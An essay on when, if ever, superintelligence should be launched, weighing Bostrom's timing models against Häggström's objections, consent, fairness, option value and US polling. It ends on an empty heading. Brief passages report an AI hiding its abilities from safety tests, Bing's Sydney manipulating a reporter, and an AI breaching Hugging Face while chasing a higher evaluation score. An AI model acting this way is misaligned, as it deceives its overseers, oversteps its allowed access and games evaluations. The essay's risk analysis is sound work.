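*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes buying insurance from two other responses to risk. Self-insurance makes a loss smaller, as a sprinkler system does, and self-protection makes it less likely, as replacing faulty wiring does. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the same distinctions to the security of countries.

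Research on aligning AI is mostly like replacing old wiring to make a fire less likely. Some other precautions, such as preserving the means to rebuild after a disaster, are more like installing sprinklers to limit the damage. Neither resembles buying an insurance policy, which leaves both the chance of fire and the damage unchanged.

This matters because the amount of insurance people buy is a poor guide to how much they should spend on prevention. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, studied things that money cannot replace, such as family snapshots, good health or the life of a child. If insurance is available at a fair price, a cautious person will fully insure something replaceable but usually not something irreplaceable. The person keeps buying cover only until

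*U*ₐ′(*W*ₐ) = *U*ᵦ′(*W*ᵦ).

Here *W*ₐ is the person's wealth if the loss happens and *W*ᵦ is their wealth if it doesn't. Each side of the equation is the benefit of one more dollar in one of these two situations. A bereaved parent may be far worse off but have no greater use for money. Cook and Graham note that a household would want life insurance on each member equal to that person's net financial contribution plus funeral expenses. For a dependent child, that amount would be negative.

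It can make sense for parents to buy no insurance on a child's life and still spend money on keeping the child safe. Cook and Graham prove that, for most irreplaceable things, the value of protection is greater than the amount of insurance a person would buy at a fair price. Their model does not cover extinction, an extreme case in which no payment could benefit anyone afterwards. The right amount of insurance is then zero, but preventing the loss could still be worth a great deal.

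Prevention is also worth more when insurance is unavailable. Cook and Graham borrow an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a town has one fire a year that does $10,000 of damage. Without fire insurance, the residents are willing to pay $12,000 a year for a fire engine that would prevent the fire. If they could insure one another, the engine would be worth only $10,000 to them. Humanity cannot insure itself against its own extinction in this way, because fair insurance requires a large group of insurers whose total wealth is the same whether or not the loss occurs.

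As with insurance, spending money to guard against a disaster can be worthwhile even if the disaster is unlikely. But the comparison does not show that a "modest" sum is enough. The right budget depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Suppose $10 billion of research would cut the chance of everyone dying from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. It would save 800,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. But unlike an insurance policy, which pays out as promised, the research might achieve nothing, and the money would then be wasted.

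The comparison also makes it seem natural to carry on as before, because an insured household still cooks dinner and lights the fire. But prevention sometimes requires stopping, as when an electrician finds dangerous wiring and turns off the power until it is repaired. Accepting the case for fire safety therefore doesn't rule out a pause in AI development.

### Repeating a final risk

A risk that seems tolerable once can become intolerable when people keep taking it. If each release of a new AI model has an independent probability *p* of wiping out humanity, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 2 percent risk and 35 releases, this is

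0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49.

The 2 percent comes from Scott Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023). He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as they have answers. He admitted his own might be as high as 0.02. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger.

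In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson estimated about a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

Häggström's warning that the same 2 percent would apply to every release is a strong objection to using the Faust parameter as a rule for individual models. It does not refute Aaronson's original statement, which was about a single, enormous prize. But anyone who accepts a total risk of 2 percent has to divide it among every company's releases. With 35 equally risky releases, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

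Repeating a risk is much less worrying when people can recover from the loss. A manufacturer whose products each have a 2 percent chance of needing an expensive recall can launch 35 of them, expect fewer than one recall, and pay for any recall with the profits from the others. If the third of 35 AI releases caused extinction, it would also destroy the benefits of the remaining 32.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent and equal. The total would be lower if surviving the early releases were good evidence that later ones were safe, and higher if each model were more dangerous than the last.

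### The value of a longer life

Bostrom's simplest model involves no repetition, because people launch superintelligence either once or never. The model also assumes that 1,400 years of life are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40 years, and its 97 percent threshold depends on this.

Bostrom doubts that most people see it this way. He thinks people might refuse a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them, even if heads also brought $10,000 or an extra year of life. For someone with 40 years left, heads would give 80 years and tails none, so the average without the bonus is still 40. People who refuse apparently value the second 40 years less than the first.

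Bostrom represents this with a standard formula from economics,

*u*(*x*) = *x*¹⁻ᵍ/(1 − *g*),

where *x* is the amount of life and *g* is its curvature, a measure of how quickly extra years lose value. If *g* is zero, every year counts equally. He takes 0.26 as a typical value from research in health economics, with 0.15 and 0.35 as low and high alternatives.

To see the effect on a single launch, suppose that death has a value of zero and people do not discount the future. Launching is then worthwhile if the risk is below

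1 − (40/1,400)¹⁻ᵍ.

The table applies this illustration to four values of *g*. It also shows how many years heads would have to offer a person with 40 years left to make the coin flip worth taking.

| Curvature *g* | Years needed for the coin flip | Threshold risk for a launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 97% |
| 0.26 | 102 | 93% |
| 0.35 | 116 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 1,280 | 51% |

Bostrom's typical value for curvature hardly changes the result. The value in the last row is far outside his range, and even with that value people would accept a 50 percent chance of death. Bostrom combines curvature with a discount rate, which gives it a larger effect. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a curvature of 0.26 lowers the threshold from 44 to 35 percent.

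We can learn little from the coin flip about which row describes a particular person. Anyone with a curvature above zero refuses the basic version, and anyone above about 0.02 refuses even with the extra year. Asking how many years a person would need from heads to accept the flip would be more informative. Someone who would refuse 1,000 years has a curvature of at least 0.78. The estimates from health economics may not apply here either, because nobody has lived for centuries.

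Häggström guesses that ordinary people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Under the formula, a person with 40 years left would refuse this gamble only if the curvature were above 0.99, far higher than any value Bostrom considers. If the guess is right, most of the reluctance must come from something other than curvature, such as doubt about the promised benefit or concern for humanity.

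### Will smaller failures come first?

The way repeated risks add up is less alarming if people get warnings they can survive. Weaker systems come before stronger ones, so an AI with dangerous goals may well act on them and fail before anyone builds one that could succeed. Developers could then correct the problem.

An early example is the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, known internally as Sydney. In February 2023 it told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that his wife couldn't possibly love him. Microsoft soon restricted it. Häggström also cites a growing number of cases, in laboratories and in ordinary use, where AI systems have behaved badly despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Everyone has had the chance to learn from these cases.

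If nine out of ten potential catastrophes first caused a smaller failure that led developers to fix the problem, a 2 percent risk per release would fall to 0.2 percent. Over 35 releases, the chance of extinction would fall from 51 percent to about 7 percent.

But the most dangerous systems may be the least likely to give a warning. Häggström argues that safety tests seem to have worked mainly because models have not yet been capable enough to seriously challenge them. A model that recognised a test could hide its abilities until after its release. Developers would then notice failures only in systems that could not hide them, and fixing those failures might reveal little about the ones that stay hidden. Sienicki and Sienicki note that permanent disempowerment could also happen gradually, without any accident to alert people.

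Warnings are useful only if people act on them. Aaronson feared that if experts called every rude or mistaken chatbot a dangerous failure, the public would stop listening. Companies may not be acting on warnings either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reproduces a safety index from summer 2025 in which no AI company scored above a D for its planning against existential risks. Recoverable failures are a good reason to expect some learning, but not to assume that nine in ten catastrophes would be preceded by warning signs.

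### Deaths during a delay

Delay also causes irreversible losses. By Bostrom's figures, about 62 million people die each year, and a later cure will not bring them back. Those who survive a delay can still change course, which is a reason to value it, but a rule against irreversible steps is not enough to decide between launching and waiting.

One of Bostrom's readers suggested cryonics, the preservation of bodies at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If it works, some deaths during a delay would be reversible. Bostrom replied that there is "at least a somewhat decent chance" that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but that hardly anyone uses them.

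Two cases help to distinguish extinction from eight billion of these irreversible deaths happening at once. In the ordinary course of events, nearly everyone now alive will be dead in a hundred years, but humanity will continue. Oliver Habryka, in his exchange with Bostrom, imagined the opposite case, in which everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Nobody would die early, but humanity would still end.

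Habryka was confident that practically any politician would call this extremely catastrophic. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on future generations, and often leave those generations with large debts. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He is right, and his example shows why counting early deaths cannot capture everything people fear about extinction, though it does not show how much weight their other fears should have.

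Some philosophers would give enormous weight to the loss of future lives. Häggström reports a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If their lives count as much as ours, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 10 billion lost lives on average, compared with 8,000 if only people now alive count.

Häggström sees merit in this reasoning but now considers it an impractical detour, because AI threatens people who are alive today. That is a sensible reply to someone who ignores the danger, but it is less useful against Bostrom, who argues that the gamble could be good for those same people. A critic who accepts Bostrom's figures has to appeal to something not included in them, such as the end of humanity itself or the fact that most people never agreed to the gamble.

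## Who bears the risk and who is asked

A heart patient signs a consent form before an operation and can refuse, but nobody has asked humanity to consent to the risk from AI. The everyday analogies differ in who decides, who could die and who benefits, and none matches the AI decision on all three.

| Case | Who decides | Who could die | Who benefits from success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | The patient | The patient | The patient |
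| Russian roulette | The player | The player | Nobody |
| Plane | Each passenger | Everyone aboard | Everyone aboard |
| Taxi | The driver, who asks the passengers | Everyone in the car | Everyone in the car |
| Fire insurance | The household | Nobody, since buying insurance is safe | The household |
| Superintelligence | A few companies and governments | Everyone | The companies, their customers and perhaps everyone |

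In each of the everyday cases, the people in danger have a say. The plane comparison therefore leaves out part of its writers' complaint, because passengers can refuse to board, while the writers accused technology companies of putting all of humanity on the plane.

AI developers would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, unlike a factory owner who lives far from the smoke. Sharing the danger gives them a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give them permission to put others at risk, any more than it does for a drunk driver. Developers may also want things from success that most people would not get. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might have for hurrying.

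Whether surgery is justified depends partly on consent. Suppose a surgeon notices that a stranger has a failing heart, drugs him and operates. The operation may have been a good bet, but the surgeon has still wronged the stranger. A defender of the comparison could reply that doctors treat unconscious patients without asking because waiting might kill them, but most of humanity is able to answer if asked.

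### Why not give everyone a veto?

Plato thought that the sick should submit to a physician, and that people who need governing should likewise submit to someone able to govern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* uses his comparison to show how unusual the modern medical rule is. That rule lets one person with no expertise veto some treatments, even when many doctors disagree.

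In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) explains why we cannot simply extend this veto to everyone a risk affects. He thinks people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but it is a *prima facie* right, meaning that good enough reasons can override it. If it were absolute, any resident could stop anyone else from driving in the same town or heating a house with coal, and the result would be "a society of stalemates".

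So when may people expose someone else to a risk? Hansson tries out four rules, each of which repairs a fault in the one before:

1. They may do it if the benefits to anyone outweigh the risk. This is too lax. A polluting factory could make its neighbours ill as long as the rest of Sweden gained enough from it.
2. They may do it if the benefits to the person exposed outweigh the risk. This is too strict, because a pedestrian gains nothing from most of the strangers who drive past.
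3. They may also do it if several people face the same risk and the person exposed gains from the whole arrangement. This permits traffic, since everyone may drive. But it does not let people exchange different risks, as when one town puts up with a factory whose products another town uses, and the other way round.
4. They may do it only as part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

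Hansson prefers the last rule, though he grants that it has problems too. In related work he adds that the system should be equitable.

The last rule is about people's advantage and does not require anyone to ask them. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figures could therefore argue that a launch of superintelligence might satisfy it, because people now alive would gain centuries of life on average. But the rule applies to each person separately, so they would have to show that the cures would reach everyone and that the launch is also good for people who would rather have 40 safe years than a gamble on 1,400. Traffic also differs from a launch in that people can see from experience whether the rules of the road serve them, and can change the rules if they don't.

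The kind of benefit also matters. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, thinks it is right to rush an injured person to hospital to save them from chronic pain, even if the speed slightly increases the danger to pedestrians, but wrong to drive the same way only to make someone's pleasure more intense. Curing the sick is like the hospital trip, while giving extra centuries of life to people who are already content may be more like the second trip. However, his view of the hospital trip assumes that the added danger is marginal, and few people would defend the driver if every pedestrian in town had a one-in-ten chance of dying.

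### Votes instead of vetoes

Häggström draws on Hansson's work and agrees that medical consent is a poor model for engineering projects that affect whole societies. Giving every person a veto would in effect prohibit such projects, and with them much of the technological progress that has made people richer. Without that veto, some people cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it would then be wrong to call the procedure informed consent. Hansson has also objected that informed consent only lets people accept or refuse a finished proposal, when they should help work out the alternatives.

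Häggström concludes that AI companies need democratic consent instead. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and he wrote in 2025 that "we have none of this". He thinks the companies need this consent even if no catastrophe follows, because success would also transform work and the rest of society. In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, but concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would be "a bit much".

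Nobody has asked the people who would die during a delay either. Giving everyone a veto would not help, because some people would veto the launch and others the delay. Hansson says actual consent is not much help as a test when every option carries risks and everyone claims a right to avoid risks that others impose.

One reply is that Hansson's right protects people from risks that come from the actions of others. A company that decides not to build superintelligence does not give anyone heart disease. This is a good defence of a company that holds back, but a weaker one of a government that forbids everyone else to go ahead, because a ban is closer to stopping an ambulance than to declining to drive one. But a government may stop an ambulance that has a substantial chance of killing everyone in the city. Consent therefore gives people a claim to a vote on both building and holding back,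 and does not automatically favour restraint.

### The planner at the bedside

Bostrom's paper compares the consequences of launching at different times and does not discuss consent. In the forum discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that this omission undermines the surgery analogy. On his reading, a utilitarian social planner decides whether and when to operate, without regard to the patient's own preferences. Ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years does not measure. They may want their children to have happy lives, the world to survive, or their own lives to continue in a world they understand.

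Bostrom answered that the patient presumably does make the final decision about surgery, and that someone can still analyse the trade-offs to inform it. Similarly, one can work out how different choices about AI would affect various interests without saying who ought to choose. He expected the real decision to come from processes that are not "morally optimal or maximally legitimate", so he thought the main question might be how people should try to influence it. In response to Kulveit's examples, he said that people who care about their children have a reason to want a later launch, but people who care about their elderly parents have a reason to want an earlier one. On understanding the world, he said that most people already live among devices they cannot explain, and that AI might explain them.

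This reply is sound in general, since a doctor who calculates survival rates is not forcing anyone into surgery. But a patient can use those rates to decide whether to have the operation, and most people have no comparable way to refuse superintelligence. We also approve of the risky operation partly because the patient chose it. If Bostrom leaves open who should choose, the analogy can still support the claim that living people stand to gain from a launch, but it cannot show that anyone may launch on their behalf.

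A defender could go further and argue that people are confused about what they want, and that a planner who gives them longer lives is respecting their deeper preferences. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not oppose all paternalism, but he rejects a version that offers radical life extension at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone.

### Ninety-seven deaths for three long lives

A planner who works with averages also has to decide whether it matters who receives the extra years. In Bostrom's simplest model, two very different launches are equally good. The first has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and a 3 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. The second, proposed by one of his readers, is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each.

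The table adds a third launch with the same average of 42 years, as an illustration.

| Launch | A person's chance of surviving | Number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| One gamble for everyone | 3 percent | Eight billion or none |
| A lottery decides who lives | 3 percent | 240 million |
| The richest 3 percent live | Certain for the rich, zero for everyone else | 240 million |

People who care only about their own years should be indifferent between the single gamble and the lottery, because their chances are the same. In the launch for the rich, by contrast, 7.8 billion people each lose about 40 years and get nothing in return, yet the average number of years per person still goes up.

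A patient can sensibly risk 40 years of life for a chance of 1,400, because the same person bears the possible loss and the possible gain. Averaging over a population is harder to justify because the people who lose may not be the ones who gain. Hansson criticises standard risk analysis for the same reason, since it always lets a large enough advantage for some people justify a disadvantage for others. He imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a one in 1,000 risk of death. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, so counting expected deaths favours sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

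A defender of Bostrom can reasonably reply that the managers would be singling out the repairman, while a launch that kills either everyone or no one singles out nobody. If each person has the same odds and would accept them for their own sake, the average does not hide a sacrifice of some people for others. The lottery also meets these conditions, so a defender who finds it abhorrent needs another reason to reject it. One is Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing technology to progress. He also points out that a lottery has radically unequal results, which some egalitarians dislike even when the chances were equal. But the single gamble avoids that inequality only because failure kills everyone, which hardly seems a point in its favour.

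The defender could also say that 97 percent is an extreme figure from a model that Bostrom later improved. The reader who proposed the example replied that the problem remains at lower risks. By the reader's calculation, if the risk starts at 50 percent and safety research reduces it by 5 percent of its current level each year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's basic timing model is when the risk is still 32 percent. In a population of eight billion, that is equivalent to killing more than 2.5 billion people for the benefit of the rest.

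The threshold risk depends on how many people would get the treatment. Another reader worried that only about 3,000 billionaires would. In that case a successful launch would add only four and a half hours to the average life, and the threshold would be about one in 78,000. The average is a worse guide if a somewhat larger minority benefits. If one person in a hundred got 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the threshold would be 25 percent. A launch at that risk would expose the other 99 to a one-in-four chance of death with nothing to gain. Under Hansson's last rule, that launch would be wrong however much it raised the average.

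### Who gains from haste?

Even if everyone got the treatment, people would disagree about when to launch. Suppose the risk is 30 percent today and will be 10 percent in ten years, and that a 25-year-old has a 99 percent chance of surviving the wait while an 85-year-old has a 30 percent chance. Launching today gives both of them a 70 percent chance of a very long life. Waiting raises the younger person's chance to 89 percent but lowers the older person's to 27 percent. If all they want is a very long life, the 25-year-old should wait whenever today's risk is above about 11 percent, and the 85-year-old only if it is above 73 percent.

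The patient in the surgery analogy is therefore more like a hospital ward where some people are dying, others are only visiting, and the surgeon must operate on everyone at once.

Bostrom recognises this conflict. He says people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Those with a poor quality of life have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and the sick may not live to see a safer launch. He then adds *prioritarianism*, the moral view that benefits count for more when they go to people who are worse off. On this view, if the worse off gain most from an early launch, the best launch date becomes earlier.

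Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait because they have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries. He says that poor countries' younger populations narrow this gap but do not close it. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

Bostrom's argument also depends on who counts as worse off. An 80-year-old has few years left but has already had a long life. On what he calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about seventy but not much better to live far beyond that age. The young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it rests on confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study in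 which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

That study is good evidence that very old people value their lives. But it fits less well with Bostrom's claim that people in poor health can rationally accept a higher risk of death for a better life, since most of these patients would give up hardly any time to get one.

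The argument from priority has two other weak points. First, Bostrom ranks people by how their lives would go without superintelligence. Ranking them by how their lives actually turn out would put a child who dies in a failed launch among the worst off. Second, the argument assumes the benefits would reach the poor. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he leaves such questions outside his paper.

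Voting would not remove the conflict between age groups. The very old would be a minority in any election, and children, who might have the most to lose from a failed launch, could not vote. Bostrom worries that the people with influence over the launch may always be neither very old nor very sick, and so may always see reasons to wait.

### What people say when pollsters ask

Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may not match the interests in his model. They may have different beliefs about the risk, or care about grandchildren or future generations. Someone has to ask people to find out whether they accept the risk.

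Recent American surveys show large majorities for caution. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Asked whether they agreed or disagreed with three statements, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84 percent that Congress should make sure the risk of losing control of AI is addressed, and 82 percent that companies should hold off building smarter-than-human AI. Support for the off switch varied little by party, at 88 percent among Democrats and 83 percent among Republicans.

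The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds of American adults supported immediately pausing the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow and heavily regulated development. These figures total well over 100 percent, so many people apparently supported both. The institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025, according to its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

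The answers depend on the choices that pollsters offer. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a poll in which more than two-thirds of US voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence completely. But the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most voters preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no restrictions. Its survey of 10 and 11 June 2026, which also included the off-switch question, found support for oversight ranging from 59 to 78 percent, depending on how pollsters described it.

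In a Gallup poll, 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The question did not mention superintelligence or extinction, and most people would answer it with more ordinary harms in mind.

These results make it hard to claim that the American public has agreed to the gamble. They do not show that people would refuse it at any odds, because none of the questions offered a stated chance of a much longer life in exchange for a stated chance of death. Häggström's guess that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk for the prospect of living to 1,000 is therefore still untested. The surveys also covered only Americans, who are about 4 percent of the people whose lives are at stake.

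## Whether it is possible to wait

People who want a pause until companies prove that advanced AI is safe want to take the gamble later, at better odds. Most of the everyday comparisons, such as boarding a plane or playing Russian roulette, leave out that option because they offer only a yes-or-no choice now. The taxi passengers can wait for the bridge to come down, and Bostrom's patient can wait for a more skilful surgeon, so those two comparisons are closer to the AI decision, which is also about when to go ahead.

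### What it is worth to keep a choice open

*Option value* is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until more is known or the risk has fallen. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains it with a factory that costs $800, makes one widget a year forever and has no other use. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a factory built now produces output worth $1,100 on average, for a profit of $300. But a firm that waits a year can build only if the price has gone up, and so avoid a loss if it has fallen. In today's money, waiting is worth $386, so the firm should wait, and the option to do so adds $86 to the value of building now.

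If the firm had to choose between building today and never building, it should build today. A now-or-never comparison, such as Bostrom's simplest model, can therefore favour an action that is a mistake for anyone who can wait.

Environmental economists had reached a similar idea earlier, starting with Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In the version set out by Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, someone has to decide whether to develop a tract of land now or preserve it for the time being. Nobody can undo the development, and its benefits will become clear only later. If *A* is the value of acting and *N* the value of not acting, the value of learning before the decision is

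E[max(*A*, *N*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*N*]),

where E stands for an average over everything people might learn. The first term is the result of choosing after the facts are in, and the second is the result of choosing now, on averages.

Suppose people would live 40 more years without a new AI system and 60 more if it were launched successfully. The system is equally likely to be safe or to have a 60 percent chance of killing everyone. Launching gives people an expected 60 years in the first case and 24 in the second, an average of 42, so people choosing between now and never should launch. But if a year of tests would reveal which kind of system it is, people could launch a safe one and shelve a dangerous one, for an average of 50 years. Learning this would add eight years per person, while at Bostrom's death rate the year of testing would subtract only about three months.

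Information about a risk has option value only if it could change someone's decision. The same tests would therefore be worthless if a successful launch would bring 1,400 years. A system with a 60 percent risk would still offer 560 years on average, so people would launch it whatever the tests showed, and each of them would lose about 23 years by waiting for the results.

Dixit and Pindyck later wrote a standard book on investment under uncertainty. Fisher argued that the option value in their book was equivalent to the environmental one, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they differ. The environmental version measures what learning adds once someone has decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net gain from waiting. Traeger also separates out the value of being able to act later even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. For AI that part could be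 large, because safety research may reduce the risk itself.

### How long to wait

A simple rule illustrates the trade-off. Suppose that people die at a yearly rate *m*, that a launch today would carry a risk *P*, and that research reduces this risk at a yearly rate *g*. Suppose too that all anyone wants is to live through a successful launch. Waiting costs people *m*(1 − *P*) of that chance per year, because some of them die before a launch that would have succeeded. It gains them *gP* per year, because the launch becomes safer. Waiting pays as long as the gain is bigger than the cost, which means as long as

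*P* > *m*/(*m* + *g*).

In Bostrom's model, *m* is 0.025. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, *g* is about 0.105, and people should wait until the risk falls to 19 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes about nine years. When the risk is 50 percent, another year of research lowers it by five points, while only about 1.25 points are lost to deaths during the year. When the risk is 10 percent, a year of research lowers it by one point, while 2.25 points are lost to deaths.

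Someone who cares about whether humanity survives should replace *m* with the yearly chance that something other than AI ends civilisation. If that chance is 0.1 percent, the stopping point drops to 0.9 percent and the wait grows to about 38 years.

| Launch | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today lives through a successful launch | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 50% | 50% |
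| After 9 years | 19% | 64% | 80% |
| After 38 years | 0.9% | 38% | 95% |

The longest wait is best for humanity and worst for the average person now alive, who would probably die before it ended.

Binder's simple model of AGI deployment has the same structure. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the rate of background danger. Binder warned that safety research can backfire because a leader who cares only about personal survival would launch at a higher risk than humanity should accept. A new safety technique might lower the risk to 15 percent, which is low enough for that leader but far too high for humanity. In the illustration, the leader would have launched at 19 percent without the technique, so it does harm only if others would have used the extra time to prevent the launch.

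The rule gives no value to the years people live before a launch, so if research made no progress, it would favour launching at any risk below 100 percent. It spreads deaths evenly across ages, which exaggerates the harm of a short wait. It also ignores caution about large losses. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that, with a realistic degree of risk aversion, a planner acting for society would avoid developing transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. Finally, the rule assumes that the risk falls at a steady, known rate and that somebody is free to choose the launch date.

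### Bostrom's timing tables

Bostrom uses a fuller model, which counts the years people live before the launch and allows for deaths after it. For a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, he gets a wait of 9.4 years, close to what the simple rule gives. Some of his other results are below.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
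|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |
| 99% | Wait 9.5 months | Wait 1 year | Wait 1.1 years |

Both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch. When progress is very fast, researchers finish most of the work within a year or two, so there is little left to wait for, and the risk at launch is around half a percent (bottom row). When progress is very slow, people would die waiting for little improvement, so the launch is immediate, with up to an 80 percent chance of killing everyone (top row).

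The results in the slow rows also depend heavily on how people value their future. Take a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year. In the basic model, the best choice is to launch at once. If people discount future years at 3 percent, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again. If extra years gradually lose value as well, the best wait is 4.4 years. With brisk progress of 50 percent a year, the same changes move the best launch date by less than a year.

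Bostrom's case for a short pause comes from a further model, in which the speed of safety research changes once AGI exists. Researchers can then study AGI itself, rather than only weaker systems, and use its abilities in their work, so he expects a "safety windfall" followed by diminishing returns. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for about three and a half months, at 25 percent a year for the next year, and at 5 percent a year for the five years after that. Starting from 50 percent, the risk falls to 26 percent in the first 1.3 years, but only to 20 percent over the next five. The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years. The simple rule gives the same answer, because when the risk is falling at 5 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 33 percent.

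If people could also choose how soon AGI arrives, the best plan in the model is often to reach it quickly and then pause, which is the reasoning behind "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 percent, the best plan would be to have AGI now and then pause for 1.3 years.

The answer depends on the windfall, and the rates are Bostrom's assumptions, not measurements. Researchers also have to be able to study the system safely. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a breach of Hugging Face that happened while an AI was autonomously trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. If testing a system is dangerous, some of the risk comes before the pause, and hurrying towards AGI looks much less attractive.

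Bostrom's last timing model adds safety tests. Nobody knows at first how dangerous the new system is, and its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Developers run another test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. Instead of setting a launch date, the best plan is now to launch soon if the system keeps passing and go on working if it keeps failing. In the scenario just described, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system that starts with a 1 percent risk, 4.9 years for one that starts at 50 percent and 8.9 years for one that starts at 99 percent.

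Tests do not always make people more cautious. In another scenario, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because people stop holding back systems that pass. Bostrom still counts this as an improvement, since the tests save years of waiting where waiting was least needed. He adds that the tests' value depends on whether the people in charge would stop if a system failed.

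### Rivals who may not wait

All of these calculations assume that someone can choose to wait. Pindyck notes that a firm sometimes can't, such as when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one. AI companies may be in that position. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every player equally. The harm then cancels out of the equation that determines when they launch, so a worse catastrophe does not delay the launch. A player who expects a rival to launch anyway gains no safety by holding back and gives up the prize.

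That bleak result depends on the assumption that holding back leaves the danger unchanged. Suppose two companies' systems each carry an independent 10 percent risk. The total risk is 10 percent if one company launches and 19 percent if both do. Even a company that cannot stop its rival may have some reason to wait, though perhaps not enough to outweigh what it could gain by launching.

Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead taking extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. It would therefore last only a few months, which is his estimate of the current lead. Governments could impose longer pauses, alone or together.

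The longer pauses can also go wrong in more ways, and Bostrom lists fourteen. A pause might come too early, achieve nothing visible and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Work might continue in secret, in less cooperative countries or in military programmes exempt from the rules. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends and people have had no practice with the intermediate systems. Enforcing a pause might require an oppressive system of control, or a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban.

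He gives no probabilities for these, and some of them are hard to combine. For example, a pause that lets work carry on elsewhere is unlikely also to end AI development forever. Several are arguments for designing a pause well, and others, such as military competition, are problems in a race too. But the list shows that people would have to bring about the smooth fall in risk in his models. A badly designed pause could lead to as many deaths as a good one without reducing the risk.

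### What six weeks bought

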